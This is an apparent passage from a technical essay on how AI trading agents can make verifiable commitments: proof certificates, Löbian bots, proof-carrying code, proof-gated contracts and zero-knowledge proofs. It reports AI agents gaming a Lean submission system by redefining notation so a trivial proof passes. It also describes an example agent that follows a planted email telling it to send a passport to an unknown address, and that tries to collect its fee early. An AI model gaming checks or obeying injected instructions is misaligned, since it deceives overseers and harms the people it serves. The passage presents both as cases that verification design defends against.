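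The two programs don't have to be copies. In Critch's example of exact-match programs, changing a comment ruins cooperation, but a certified agent would only need a new certificate for the new fingerprint. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. But against a program that always defects, the four-line program earns 0, the same as it would by defecting, so a firm that tries certification when no one else does loses only what it spent on the proof.

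K would be worthless if nobody could produce a K-certificate, because it would never require anything and every program would satisfy it, including one that always defects. If even one valid certificate exists, a program that always defects violates K by playing D in response to it.

### Why K needs no Löbian argument

DupocBot needs Löb's theorem because it tries to prove what its actual opponent will do, and the opponent's move depends on DupocBot's own. K instead covers a class of inputs. Whether the sales agent's program satisfies K depends on that program and on `check`, so the firm could settle the question before the purchasing agent was written. Each agent can then conclude in one step that its opponent will cooperate, because the opponent cooperates with every holder of a valid certificate and the agent holds one.

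The conditional wording alone would not be enough. Critch and colleagues describe CIMCIC ("Cooperate If My Cooperation Implies Cooperation from the opponent"), an agent that searches for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent will too. This claim is weaker than the one DupocBot tries to prove, but it is still about the actual opponent. Critch and colleagues still need the bounded version of Löb's theorem to show that two CIMCICs cooperate.

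Conditions that mention the agent's own move can also go badly wrong. Critch and colleagues proposed DIMCID, which defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection, and cooperates otherwise. They claimed that it and a program that always cooperates would both cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues proved that with a large enough proof limit, DIMCID defects against every program. Suppose there is a short proof that DIMCID defects. Then "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects" also has a short proof, because its first half is false, and DIMCID finds that proof and defects. So if there is a short proof that DIMCID defects, it does defect, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. This argument holds whatever the opponent does. A firm could easily have written this rule into a specification as a sensible precaution. K avoids the problem because its condition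 mentions only what the opponent presents.

K refers to itself, since its text mentions K-certificates. The diagonal lemma, a standard result in logic that lets a formula refer to its own text, is one way to make this precise. Barasz and colleagues use it to let FairBot refer to its own code. With a general proof checker, K is then the statement that the program plays C on every input that contains a proof of K about the opponent.

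A second way suits proof systems that generate a verification key for each statement they handle. The key depends on the text of K, so that text cannot contain the key. The four-line program solves this by taking the key as an input. K then becomes "for every key, fingerprint and piece of evidence that `check` accepts, this program plays C". The designers can write this sentence first and generate the key afterwards. Both agents must then use the published key. If a firm fed its program a made-up key, it could make every supplier's certificate fail and withhold from everyone without violating K. The evidence about which program is running therefore has to cover the key as well.

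### Who sends first

One agent has to send its certificate first. A K-certificate commits that agent to nothing unless a valid certificate comes back, so the agent avoids the risk that the first party to perform takes in most exchanges, as when a buyer pays in advance and never receives the goods.

Suppose the purchasing agent has sent its certificate. If the sales agent replies with a valid certificate, its own program must play C, and both earn 2. If it doesn't reply, the purchasing agent plays D, and the sales agent can earn at most 0. The sales agent could replace its program after reading the purchasing agent's certificate, but the new program would need its own certificate, so the sales agent still couldn't defect while the purchasing agent cooperates.

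An unreliable connection puts the second sender at risk instead. If the sales agent's reply gets lost, the sales agent still plays C because it has received a valid certificate, but the purchasing agent has received nothing and plays D. The sales agent earns −1 and the purchasing agent 3. If replies get lost with probability q, the sales agent earns 2 − 3q on average, which is positive for any q below 2/3. However, the purchasing firm would profit from filtering out the reply before its program receives it. Better wording cannot prevent this, because the cheating takes place outside the program and K remains true of the program itself. The agents would need a delivery channel that neither firm controls.

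### How reliable a certificate has to be

Certificates will not be perfect, so it helps to know how much error the arrangement can tolerate. The figures below come from simple arithmetic on the payoffs that Duclaux and colleagues use, and are not results from their paper.

Let p be the probability that an opponent with an accepted certificate cooperates. The certified program plays C against it and earns 2 with probability p and −1 otherwise, for an average of 3p − 1. Mutual defection earns 0, so accepting the certificate is better when p exceeds 1/3.

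| Probability p that the certified opponent cooperates | Average payoff, 3p − 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.33 | about 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 1.70 |
| 0.99 | 1.97 |

With general payoffs, the threshold is (P − S)/(R − S), which rises steeply as the loss from being cheated grows. If S is −10 instead of −1, p must exceed 5/6.

As the previous section showed, forging a certificate is worthwhile when its probability of success, f, exceeds (R − P)/(T − P), which is 2/3 here. If the reward for cheating rises from T = 3 to T = 10, as it might when an order is unusually easy to resell, forgery is worthwhile once f exceeds 1/5. The threshold for p doesn't change, because T doesn't affect the victim's loss.

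A check can meet one threshold and fail the other. Suppose it accepts everyone, and half of all agents are forgers. Then p is 1/2, and an honest agent that cooperates with every accepted partner averages 0.5, which is better than 0. But the forgers average 1.5, because they earn 3 from each honest partner and 0 from each other. More firms would switch to forging, and p would fall until cooperating with accepted partners averaged no more than 0. A verifier that looks only at its own recent results could miss this until many firms had switched.

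Estimating f takes care because a false claim can be accepted in more than one way. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) describes certificates showing that a hidden system meets a formal specification. It distinguishes the soundness of the method that establishes the property from the soundness of the cryptographic proof, and warns against confusing them. Even if the cryptographic error is one in a billion, a false claim can still be accepted if the method that analyses the program has a bug.

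If producing the proof reduces the payoff by c per deal, the certified program averages 3p − 1 − c, and p has to exceed (1 + c)/3. At c = 0.5 that threshold is 1/2, and at c = 2 even a perfect certificate isn't worth having. A higher c also makes forgery more attractive. An honest firm now earns 2 − c, so if forging is free, a firm does better by forging when f exceeds (2 − c)/3, which is also 1/2 at c = 0.5.

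A proof of K covers every opponent, so reusing it lowers the cost per deal. In the scheme of *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking*, the prover also computes its proof once. A proof that costs 50 adds 0.5 to the cost of each deal if it is used for 100 deals, or 0.05 if it is used for 1,000. But every change to the program requires a new certificate. If a firm updated its agent weekly and made 20 deals a week, the same proof would cost 2.5 per deal, more than the 2 the firm earns from cooperating.

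### Turning away unconditional cooperators

K requires nothing of a program whose opponent presents nothing, so a program that always plays C satisfies K and can hold a certificate. A verifier loses nothing by accepting the certificate, but could have earned 3 instead of 2 by defecting.

Barasz and colleagues argue that an agent should defect against an unconditional cooperator and take the payoff of 3. They compare such a cooperator to a cold virus that "could" mutate and put its host in hospital but doesn't. Nobody feels obliged to repay the virus by infecting friends. They admit the example is facetious, and note that if people cared about the virus as they do about their friends, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. A purchasing firm may well care in this way about a supplier that always ships sound goods.

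A less ruthless argument concerns the other agents in the population. Critch and colleagues point out that programs like PrudentBot, which defects against unconditional cooperators, could drive them out of a population, and that programs that always defect would then find it harder to survive. DupocBot doesn't have this effect. In Duclaux and colleagues' simulations with eight fully transparent programs, the unconditional cooperator survived to the end in 962 of 1,000 populations. In one of the equilibria they list, both players choose the unconditional cooperator with probability 2/3 and DupocBot with probability 1/3. With these two programs, the unconditional cooperator's probability can't go above 2/3, because at that point a program that always defects earns 3 in two thirds of its games, an average of 2. This limit matches the threshold for forgery because a cheat earns the same 3 whether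 it has forged a certificate or met a partner that doesn't require one.

A stricter specification excludes programs that always cooperate. Let K* be the statement "this program plays C whenever its opponent presents a valid K*-certificate, and D on every other input". The four-line program also satisfies K* if it has a key for K*, and its last line supplies the extra part of the proof. A program that always cooperates violates K* because it plays C even when the message is blank. It therefore can't get a certificate, and programs with K*-certificates defect against it.

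K* works because it covers what a program does in situations other than the present one. Barasz and colleagues proved that their proof-based agents need similar information. An agent that considers only how its opponent treats it, and that provably cooperates with FairBot, must also cooperate with unconditional cooperators. PrudentBot avoids this by checking how its opponent would treat a program that always defects.

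### Certifying that a search found nothing

The second half of K* is easy to prove because it concerns a single string that the opponent has presented and `check` has rejected. A slightly different wording, "this program defects against unconditional cooperators, whatever they present", is much harder to prove because the firm has to show that no string would pass `check` on behalf of an unconditional cooperator.

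Other agents may need claims of this kind too. A trusting purchasing agent might work like CupodBot and pay unless it finds a proof of at most k characters that the supplier will cheat. To convince the supplier that it will pay, it would have to certify that this search fails. Such a certificate always exists in principle, since the search is finite and a proof could list every string and show that none is such a proof, but that list grows exponentially with k. Duclaux and colleagues show that a certificate of failure cannot always fit within the search's own limit of k characters. They use a program called AntiBot, which searches for a proof of at most k characters that it defects against its own copy, then cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't.

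1. Suppose that a proof of at most k characters exists. The proof system is sound, so AntiBot defects.
2. But AntiBot's search would find this proof, and AntiBot would cooperate. It can't do both, so no such proof exists.
3. The search therefore fails, and AntiBot defects. The statement it was trying to prove is true.
4. Now suppose that every failed search had a certificate of failure short enough to yield, within k characters, a proof of what the program then does. For AntiBot, this would be a proof of at most k characters that it defects.
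5. Step 2 ruled out exactly that proof. So some failed searches have no certificate within their own limit.

AntiBot is contrived, but the difficulty also affects friendlier programs. CupodTrollBot cooperates with every program except CupodBot, which it recognises by searching for a proof that the opponent's text is CupodBot's. Against DupocBot this search fails, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. DupocBot can cooperate in return only if it can prove, within k characters, that a search with the same limit k fails, and nobody knows whether such a proof fits. Comparing the two texts directly would avoid the problem, because the result of a comparison is easy to prove. Developers who want others to be able to certify their programs would do well to avoid decisions that rest on failed searches.

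Duclaux and colleagues trace the uncertainty to a question about consistency. In a contradictory proof system, every statement has a proof. If their system S contained a short contradiction, every proof search with a slightly larger limit would succeed. A proof that one of these searches fails therefore also proves that S contains no short contradiction. Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof of at most n characters ends in a contradiction. S can prove Con(n) for each particular n, again by a finite check, but it is unclear how long the shortest proof is. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that its length grows at least as fast as some fixed power of n. Duclaux and colleagues use the name "bounded consistency problem" for the question of whether about n characters are enough, which is still open as far as they know. The outcomes of nine of the 78 pairings among their twelve programs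 depend on the answer.

### PrudentBot's stronger proof system

PrudentBot runs into the same obstacle when there is no limit on the length of proofs. Its second test requires a proof that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. A copy of PrudentBot does defect against such a program, but only because it finds no proof that the program cooperates. Proving that the copy defects therefore requires proving that Peano Arithmetic has no proof of this false statement. Peano Arithmetic cannot prove that about itself, because it would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed to be impossible for a consistent system of this kind.

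Barasz and colleagues therefore run the second test in a stronger system, PA+1, which is Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. This axiom makes the proof easy, so two PrudentBots cooperate. Two PrudentBots would not cooperate if both tests used plain Peano Arithmetic. An even stronger system for the second test would let PrudentBot cooperate with more programs at no extra risk.

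Critch and colleagues asked whether a PrudentBot with limited proofs exists. Duclaux and colleagues built one that uses the same system and the same limit k for both tests. It defects against an unconditional cooperator, as intended. When it plays its own copy or DupocBot, both programs cooperate if the proof that a search fails fits within k, and both defect if it doesn't. So it is unknown whether two of these programs cooperate.

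In their setting all programs search the same system, and only a larger limit could help. A certificate's proof, however, can use a different system from the one the program searches. If a program searches for proofs in Peano Arithmetic, its developer can write the certificate in PA+1. Even AntiBot's defection then has a short proof, because a successful search would yield a contradiction in Peano Arithmetic, which the extra axiom rules out. The verifier doesn't have to trust anything new, since anyone who relies on proofs in Peano Arithmetic already assumes that it is consistent. The same problem arises for a program that searches PA+1, because certificates for its failed searches would need a still stronger system. It doesn't arise for a program that only checks the evidence it receives, like the four-line program.

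### When two specifications meet

Suppose a rival body publishes specification M, "this program plays C whenever its opponent presents a valid M-certificate". The purchasing agent holds a K-certificate and the sales agent an M-certificate. Both certificates are genuine, but each agent rejects the other's, and both agents earn 0. The rejections are justified, because M commits the sales agent to cooperating only with holders of M-certificates, and the purchasing agent doesn't have one. This is CliqueBot's problem at the level of specifications, which have to match even though the programs can differ.

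Programs that read each other's full code are better at cooperating with programs of a different design. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) examined four: DupocBot, CIMCIC, a version of PrudentBot, and his own ε-grounded FairBot. ε-grounded FairBot cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its move. Oesterheld proved that any two of the four cooperate and are in equilibrium, provided PrudentBot isn't too strict. CliqueBot isn't compatible with any of them.

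A small difference in the wording of PrudentBot's condition can prevent cooperation. Oesterheld's version requires proof that the opponent defects against an unconditional defector with probability at least θ. The grounded FairBot defects against one with probability 1 − ε. If ε is 0.05 and θ is 0.95, the two cooperate. If θ is 0.99 instead, PrudentBot defects, and the FairBot cooperates only 5% of the time. With the payoffs used here, PrudentBot then averages 0.15 and the FairBot −0.05, when each could have had 2.

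Agents that see only certificates could all agree on one specification. This makes checking as fast as possible, but everyone depends on whoever writes the standard, and any improvement splits the population between the old version and the new one. Alternatively, an agent could accept any specification that provably implies its own. "This program plays C within one day whenever its opponent presents a valid K-certificate" implies K, so a holder of K can safely accept it. "This program plays C whenever its opponent presents a valid K-certificate and has a good credit rating" does not imply K, because it demands more of the partner. The sender can attach the proof of the implication, which somebody has to write only once for each pair of specifications. This rule works well for new versions of a standard, but it doesn't help with K and M, since neither implies the other.

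The most permissive rule would be to accept any evidence from which the verifier can prove that the sender will cooperate with it. This is DupocBot's rule, which relies on Löb's theorem and a search for proofs. It allows for large differences between agents. Barasz and colleagues note that two FairBots can cooperate even if their proof systems contradict each other, as long as both include a suitable common core. But the rule gives up the quick check that made certificates attractive. Critch and colleagues describe the same trade-off between freedom in how agents are built and speed of verification for programs that read code.

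Rival standards have a simpler remedy. A sales agent can run a program that plays C when shown a valid K-certificate or M-certificate, and obtain certificates for both standards. It then cooperates with both groups. It must accept only standards for which it holds a certificate, or it will cooperate with agents that defect against it and earn −1 each time.

K* rules this remedy out because it requires D on every input other than a valid K*-certificate, so a program that also honours M violates it. Where several standards are likely to coexist, the designers could narrow the clause to "D when the opponent presents nothing". Programs that cooperate with everyone would still fail, and holders of two certificates would pass. But a program that cooperates with anyone who sends any message would also pass.

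## Proofs that travel with the code

Specification K defines what a firm has to prove about its agent. In 1996, George Necula and Peter Lee showed how a proof about a program can convince someone who distrusts the program's author. They called their method proof-carrying code, and their first example was a packet filter.

### The packet filter

A packet filter is a small function that decides which packets of data arriving from the network an application wants. The application gives the filter to the operating system, which runs it internally with full access to the computer's memory, so a malicious filter could overwrite anything there. The operating system could check every memory access while the filter runs, or interpret a restricted language instead of running machine code, but both methods slow down a function that has to run for every packet.

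With proof-carrying code, the check takes place once, before the filter runs:

1. The operating system publishes a policy. Here, a filter may only access the packet and a small scratch area of memory.
2. The filter's author derives a formula from the machine code and the policy. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy.
3. The author finds a proof of the formula, usually with an automated prover, and attaches it to the code.
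4. The operating system derives the formula again from the code it received, and a small checker tests whether the attached proof proves it.
5. If the checker accepts, the filter runs at full speed without further checks. Otherwise the operating system discards it.

Suppose, to simplify, that every packet has a length n of at least 64 bytes and the filter reads the byte at position 12, counting from 0. The formula is "12 < n for every n ≥ 64", which has a one-line proof. Now suppose the filter also reads a number h between 0 and 255 from the packet and then reads the byte at position 14 + h. The formula now requires 14 + h < n in every case, which fails when n = 64 and h = 50. The author can fix this by adding a line that tests whether 14 + h < n before the filter reads that byte. The formula then covers only the cases that pass the test, so the proof is again trivial.

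Nobody has to protect the code or the proof in transit. If someone alters either, the checker accepts the package only if the proof still shows that the code obeys the policy, so a package that passes does none of the harm the policy was meant to prevent.

### Hard to find, easy to check

A formal proof is a list of steps, each applying a rule from a fixed set. The checker goes through the list once and confirms that each step applies its rule correctly. Finding a proof is harder, because the number of possible sequences of steps grows exponentially with their length, as in DupocBot's search. Proof-carrying code leaves the search to the program's author, who also knows best why the program is safe.

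Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, allows proofs about particular programs but rules out a general test. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, an agent could be built to run any program P to the end and then pay in full. This agent pays in full on every order exactly when P eventually stops. A general test for the property "pays in full on every order" would therefore reveal whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. The same argument applies to the packet filter's policy if the agent makes a forbidden memory access instead of a payment.

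But the theorem concerns a method that works for every program, while an author needs a proof about only one and can write that program to make the proof easier. For example, the author can put a fixed limit on every loop, add tests like the one above, and avoid decisions that depend on an open-ended search. The four-line program for K is easy to prove things about for the same reason.

Some safe programs will still have no proof. If every filter that obeys the policy had one, a computer could search for a proof while running the filter on one packet after another to look for a violation. One of the two searches would always succeed, so the question would be decidable, which it is not. The checker therefore rejects safe filters that have no proof along with the dangerous ones. This does the operating system no harm, and the author can write a different filter. The same rejection may do more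 harm to an agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma, since an honest program that satisfies K but has no certificate earns −1.

### What the recipient still trusts

The recipient no longer has to trust the author, but it still relies on the checker, the logic, the specification and often a compiler.

The checker should be small enough for people to examine closely, as Lean's kernel is. In *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) consider this design well suited to AI-assisted mathematics. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, notes in *Why Lean?* that several independent kernels exist, and users can export proofs to be checked elsewhere. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) point out in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* that if a recipient requires several checkers to accept the same statement, only one of them has to be sound.

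A proof also depends on its axioms, and Lean has a placeholder called "sorry" that stands in for a missing proof. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* describes an automatic safeguard in which Lean lists the axioms behind all 56 of the software's definitions and theorems at every build, and the build fails if the list has changed.

The specification may leave out a requirement, or the checker may receive a different statement from the one intended. A statement written as text gets its meaning from the definitions around it, so a dishonest producer could redefine a symbol to turn the statement into "true" and then submit a trivial proof. According to Ciliberto and colleagues, AI agents have already exploited notation in a Lean submission system in this way. The recipient should therefore construct the statement itself, as the operating system does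 in step 4. Even a correct statement may describe only a model of the software. The Lean proofs for *PerMIT* (2026), a system that protects the stored memory of language-model agents, do not establish that the deployed software matches the model.

Programmers usually write source code and prove things about it, but the computer runs machine code that a compiler produces from it, so a bug in the compiler can break a property that the source code had. A certified compiler, such as CompCert for the language C, comes with a proof that its translations are always faithful. A certifying compiler translates the proof together with the code, so that each output has its own proof. In *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* (2026), Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist and former doctoral student of Necula, compares a certified compiler to a building contractor that has convinced experts it builds only good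 houses, and a certifying compiler to one that delivers every house with documents that let experts check it.

A sales agent that distrusts the purchasing firm would prefer the certifying compiler. A certified compiler helps only if the firm actually used it, and the sales agent would have to compile the source code itself to be sure of that. With a certifying compiler, the sales agent can check the proof about the machine code without seeing the source or trusting the compiler.

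### Agents that trade code

Chlipala is interested in AI agents that pass skills to one another as code, much as bacteria exchange genes. Copying a working module is much faster than learning the skill. But an agent that buys a module needs to know that it is safe, and a digital signature only shows where it came from. In the event-stream incident, a new maintainer took over a popular JavaScript package and added a vulnerability that appeared only in certain circumstances involving bitcoin. A signature would not have helped, because the package came from its official source.

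Chlipala proposes that agents attach proofs to the modules they sell, which would let them trade even with competitors that have good reason to distrust them. He distinguishes three kinds of specification. Functional correctness describes exactly what a module computes, and often takes the most work to prove. Isolation requires only that the module not interfere with the rest of the system, as in the packet-filter policy. Side-channel security requires that secrets not leak through, for example, a computation's running time. A sandbox, which runs untrusted code in a restricted environment, can't establish functional correctness, typically doesn't stop side-channel leaks, and often can respond to misbehavior only by halting the program.

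He also warns that a proof is only as good as the theorem it proves. A proof of the wrong specification may leave the buyer worse off than no proof, because the buyer feels safe. Suppose the purchasing agent buys a price-forecasting module from a supplier, with a proof that the module reads only past prices and sends no data to anyone. The proof may be correct even if the module's forecasts are 5% too high, and the purchasing agent would then overpay the supplier on every order.

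With proof-carrying code, the sales agent would publish K as its policy, and the purchasing firm would send its program with a proof. The sales agent would no longer have to search for a proof, but the purchasing firm would still have to disclose its whole program, because the sales agent needs the code to derive the formula in step 4. Machine code contains no comments, but it contains the price limit of 90 and the weights of any model the agent uses, and hiding the code from whoever checks the proof takes cryptography.

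The author of a packet filter loses nothing by handing over the code, because the operating system needs it anyway to run the filter. The operating system also runs exactly the code it checked. The sales agent doesn't run the purchasing agent, so it would need separate evidence that the firm uses the program it sent.

### A handshake for Stag Hunts

Other systems leave the agent's code alone and restrict what the agent can do. In *Lean-Verified Handshake*, Ondras (2026) routes all agents through a wrapper, a program to which each agent attests whether it will cooperate. Ondras proved in Lean that in every Stag Hunt game, attesting cooperation is never worse than attesting defection and is sometimes better. The theorem covers any number of players, with equal or unequal payoffs.

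The earlier Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a Stag Hunt if disputes become so expensive that an agent that cheats a cooperator earns T = 1.5 instead of 3, while the other payoffs stay at R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1. Mutual cooperation is then a Nash equilibrium of the original game, because an agent that expects cooperation does better to cooperate. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because an agent that expects defection does better to defect.

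Cooperation is easier to reach in a Stag Hunt than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because an agent that knows its partner will cooperate has no reason to defect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that agent could earn 3 instead of 2 by defecting. Doubt can still prevent cooperation in a Stag Hunt, because if the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p − 1 on average and defecting earns 1.5p, so cooperating is better only when p exceeds 2/3. At even odds, cooperating earns 0.5 and defecting 0.75, and game theorists call defection risk-dominant in this case.

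A simple wrapper shows how a result like Ondras's can arise. It makes both agents cooperate if both attest cooperation, and makes both defect otherwise. Attesting cooperation earns an agent 2 if the other agent does the same and 0 if it doesn't, while attesting defection always earns 0. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but both agents would be better off in the cooperative one. In Ondras's theorem, too, mutual cooperation is the only Nash equilibrium where no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off.

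The same arithmetic works in a Prisoner's Dilemma as long as the wrapper actually controls the moves. The games differ when an agent can attest that it will cooperate and then defect. Defecting would earn it 1.5 in the Stag Hunt, less than the 2 for cooperating, but 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents would gain by defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the wrapper has to prevent it.

Ondras's proof assumes a trusted oracle, a source whose attestations are always true. The Lean code states this assumption and includes one example of an oracle that satisfies it and one that doesn't. Even in a Stag Hunt, a bare promise can't replace the oracle. An agent that plans to defect because it doubts its partner still earns more if the partner cooperates, so it also has a reason to promise cooperation. Ondras only sketches how secure hardware and digital credentials might provide true attestations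 for agents whose workings nobody can see, which is most of the problem for two firms that want to know how each other's agents decide.

### A proof for every action

Ciliberto and colleagues address agents that do have a reason to cheat. In their system, two parties sign a formal contract with clauses that must hold at every moment, and usually a deadline and a goal that triggers payment. The agent doing the work runs inside the Airlock, an isolated environment with open software that both parties verify before signing. The agent can affect the outside world only through the contract's tools, and with each tool call it must supply a Lean proof that the call keeps the clauses true. The Airlock generates the statement to be proved, checks the proof, and runs the call only if the proof is correct.

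In their main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract has these terms:

- The agency's agent may commit at most €2,000, including fees.
- It may send the family's passport only to the consulate.
- It may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. A language model gives the ratings, using a prompt that both sides fixed at signing.
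- The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's €300 fee. The agency receives the fee once its agent proves that all three nights are booked and the visa has been granted. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the money back.

The agency's agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the statement to be proved is false and the booking fails. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5, and when it asks again, the Airlock returns the recorded 5. It then tries the Hotel Aurora, which gets an 8, and books a night for €900. Later it downloads an email, supposedly from a visa office, with instructions to send the passport to an unknown address. The agent tries to follow them, but it can't prove that the address is the consulate's, so the passport isn't sent. The agent also tries to collect the fee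 early and fails because the visa is still pending. Once the bookings are complete and the consulate has granted the visa, the same request succeeds, and the family can't withhold payment.

The Airlock doesn't have to detect the commission or recognise the email as an attack. It needs only the proof, whose statement has two parts. Let C(s) mean that state s satisfies the clauses, and let D(i, s, s′) mean that, according to the tool's model, a call with input i in state s can lead to state s′. For every state s that satisfies the clauses and fits what the agent can see, the proof must establish that

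- some s′ exists with D(i, s, s′), and
- C(s′) holds for every s′ with D(i, s, s′).

The second part covers everything that could happen during the call. The first excludes calls that the model doesn't cover at all, which would otherwise satisfy the second automatically. Conditions may change while the agent looks for its proof, so the proof has to remain valid for a stated number of the Airlock's update steps.

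To satisfy the budget, a booking for q euros after the €900 night at the Aurora needs only a proof that 900 + q ≤ 2000. The agent can therefore book the other two nights at €500 each, for a total of €1,900. A fixed limit of €600 per night would also have protected the budget, but it would have rejected the night at the Aurora. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that no safe rule based on the same information and models can permit more calls than theirs. If no algorithm can decide which of the required statements are true, any safe rule that a computer can apply by itself must reject some calls that an agent could make under theirs.

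The central theorem is that the clauses hold from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever calls and proofs the agent submits. The proof is by induction. The contract starts in a state that satisfies the clauses, and no permitted call or step by the Airlock can break them. A second theorem is that at most one of three outcomes occurs: the contract never starts, the agent proves the goal and receives payment, or the Airlock terminates the contract. Further theorems extend these guarantees from the Airlock's records to the real world and to every possible agent, including a malicious one. If there is a deadline, payment or termination also begins in time.

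The guarantees depend on seven assumptions, none of which requires the agent to behave well.

| Assumption | What has to be true | How it could fail on the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets a false proof through |
| Coverage | The models include everything a call can cause | A hotel adds a fee that the model omits |
| Initialisation and control | The Airlock's own steps establish and preserve the clauses | The Airlock starts the refund too late |
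| Execution integrity | The Airlock runs exactly the call it checked | Someone changes the price after the check |
| Fidelity | The records describe the world correctly | A room appears as held after the hotel has cancelled it |
| Adequacy | The clauses protect what the parties care about | Nothing requires the hotels to be in the right city |
| Isolation | The agent has no way around the Airlock | The agent has its own access to the payment account |

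The first four are enough for the clauses to hold in the records. Fidelity and adequacy connect the records to the world, and they depend on hotels, banks and the people who write the contract, so a proof checker alone can't settle them. The language model that rates hotels is another weak point, because a hotel could write its description to get a high score.

Ciliberto and colleagues formalised their system in Lean but report no measurements of agents using it. They leave open whether agents can find the proofs in time, whether contracts capture what people want, and whether the work gets done at an acceptable cost. They say an evaluation should count completed tasks as well as violations, because a system that rejects every call would have no violations but complete no tasks.

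### Certifying a procedure or gating its actions

Each proof in these contracts certifies a single action. It contains no information about how the agent decides, so the agency could replace its agent halfway through the trip without affecting the guarantee. A K-certificate covers a whole program and every message it might receive, but each new version of the program needs another proof.

Which approach costs less depends on how often the program changes. In the earlier example, a proof of K added 0.5 per deal over 100 deals, but 2.5 with weekly updates. If a gated deal takes eight calls and each call's proof costs 0.1, the proofs cost 0.8 per deal, which is more than for a stable certified program but much less than for one that changes every week. Gating also works for agents too complicated to prove anything about, such as those built on neural networks.

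Unlike a certificate, gating can change the game by restricting what an agent can do. If the purchasing firm places the full price in escrow and the contract releases it when an inspection report records conforming goods, the firm can no longer withhold payment. This is a strategic commitment, a restriction on an agent's own future choices that others can rely on. As long as the report is accurate, the sales agent also can't collect payment for goods that don't conform. The Airlock can't inspect the goods, so the firms still have to agree on an inspector.

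A gate can't force an agent to make progress. An agent that never proposes a call doesn't violate any clause, and the contract can only impose a consequence, such as a refund at the deadline. A gate also has no bearing on how the agent would treat anyone outside the contract. K\*, for example, requires a program to defect against unconditional cooperators, and a record of one contract can't establish that the program would do so. Two agents meeting for the first time could exchange K-certificates at once, but to use a gate they must first agree on a contract and an Airlock.

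Gating protects the agent's code better than the information around it. Both parties can read the log of accepted calls. If the agent sends its observations to an outside company that runs its language model, that company sees them. The contract can also reveal a bargaining position. The agency knows that the family will spend up to €2,000, and no clause requires it to look for a cheaper trip. A purchasing agent that wanted to hide its limit of 90 would have to keep it out of any clause the supplier can read.

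The parties must also know which software the Airlock is running, so they still depend on a claim about a program. But this program is public and the same for every agent, so showing it reveals no trade secrets. A firm that wants to keep both its agent and its actions on its own machines needs a way to prove something about a program that the other side never sees.

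## Proofs that hide the code

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else. An ordinary proof, by contrast, persuades people by showing them why the claim holds. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea of zero-knowledge proofs in 1985. For the two firms, such a proof would remove the main drawback of proof-carrying code, which is that the sales agent needs the purchasing agent's program to check the proof.

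### What a zero-knowledge proof guarantees

A zero-knowledge proof has three properties:

- **Completeness:** an honest prover with a true claim can always convince the verifier.
- **Soundness:** a dishonest prover cannot convince the verifier of a false claim, except with negligible probability.
- **Zero knowledge:** the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the claim.

A small example uses arithmetic modulo 23, in which only the remainder after division by 23 counts. The powers of 2 are 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12 and 1, after which they repeat, so exponents matter only modulo 11. 13 is the seventh number in this list, so its exponent is 7. Cryptographers call finding the exponent the discrete logarithm problem, and nobody knows a feasible way to solve it on an ordinary computer when the modulus has many hundreds of digits.

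Suppose the prover wants to show that it knows the exponent x behind y = 13, without revealing that x = 7. It can use a procedure that Claus Schnorr published in 1989:

1. The prover picks a random number r, say 4, and sends t = 2⁴ = 16.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge e, say 3.
3. The prover sends z = r + e·x = 4 + 3·7 = 25, which is 3 modulo 11.
4. The verifier checks that 2ᶻ = t·yᵉ. Both sides equal 8, so it accepts.

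A prover that knows x always passes. A prover that could answer two different challenges after sending the same t could work out x, because the two answers would differ by x times the difference between the challenges. So a prover that doesn't know x can answer at most one of the 11 possible challenges, and with a realistic modulus its chance of passing is negligible.

The verifier learns nothing about x, because anyone can forge a record of this exchange by working backwards. The forger chooses z = 3 and e = 3, then calculates that t must be 16 for the equation to hold. Forged records look exactly like real ones, so a real one cannot contain any information about x. The real exchange convinces the verifier only because the verifier received t before choosing e.

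A prover can also use forgery honestly, to show that it knows at least one of several exponents without revealing which. It forges the parts of the proof for the exponents it does not know and answers properly for the one it knows. The verifier's challenge fixes the sum of the separate challenges, so the prover can choose all but one of them. It therefore cannot forge every part, but the verifier cannot tell which part is real.

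### Short proofs for long computations

A certificate should be a single message that other agents can check at any time, without a live exchange. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found a way to do this in 1986. The prover computes the challenge itself with a hash function, which turns any data into a short, unpredictable number. The input is everything the prover would have sent before the challenge, including t, so the prover cannot choose the challenge first. The resulting non-interactive proof also convinces third parties, unlike a record of a live exchange, which anyone could have forged.

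To prove something about a program, the prover first turns the computation into equations. For example, each step can have an equation that links the values before and after it. The secret values that satisfy the equations are called the witness. A long run can produce millions of equations, and the verifier must not see the values in them. Many proof systems therefore combine the equations into a polynomial that is zero everywhere if all of them hold. If any equation fails, the polynomial can be zero at no more points than its degree, so the verifier needs to test only one random point. With a degree of one million and 10⁷⁶ possible points, a false claim has about a 1 in 10⁷⁰ chance of passing.

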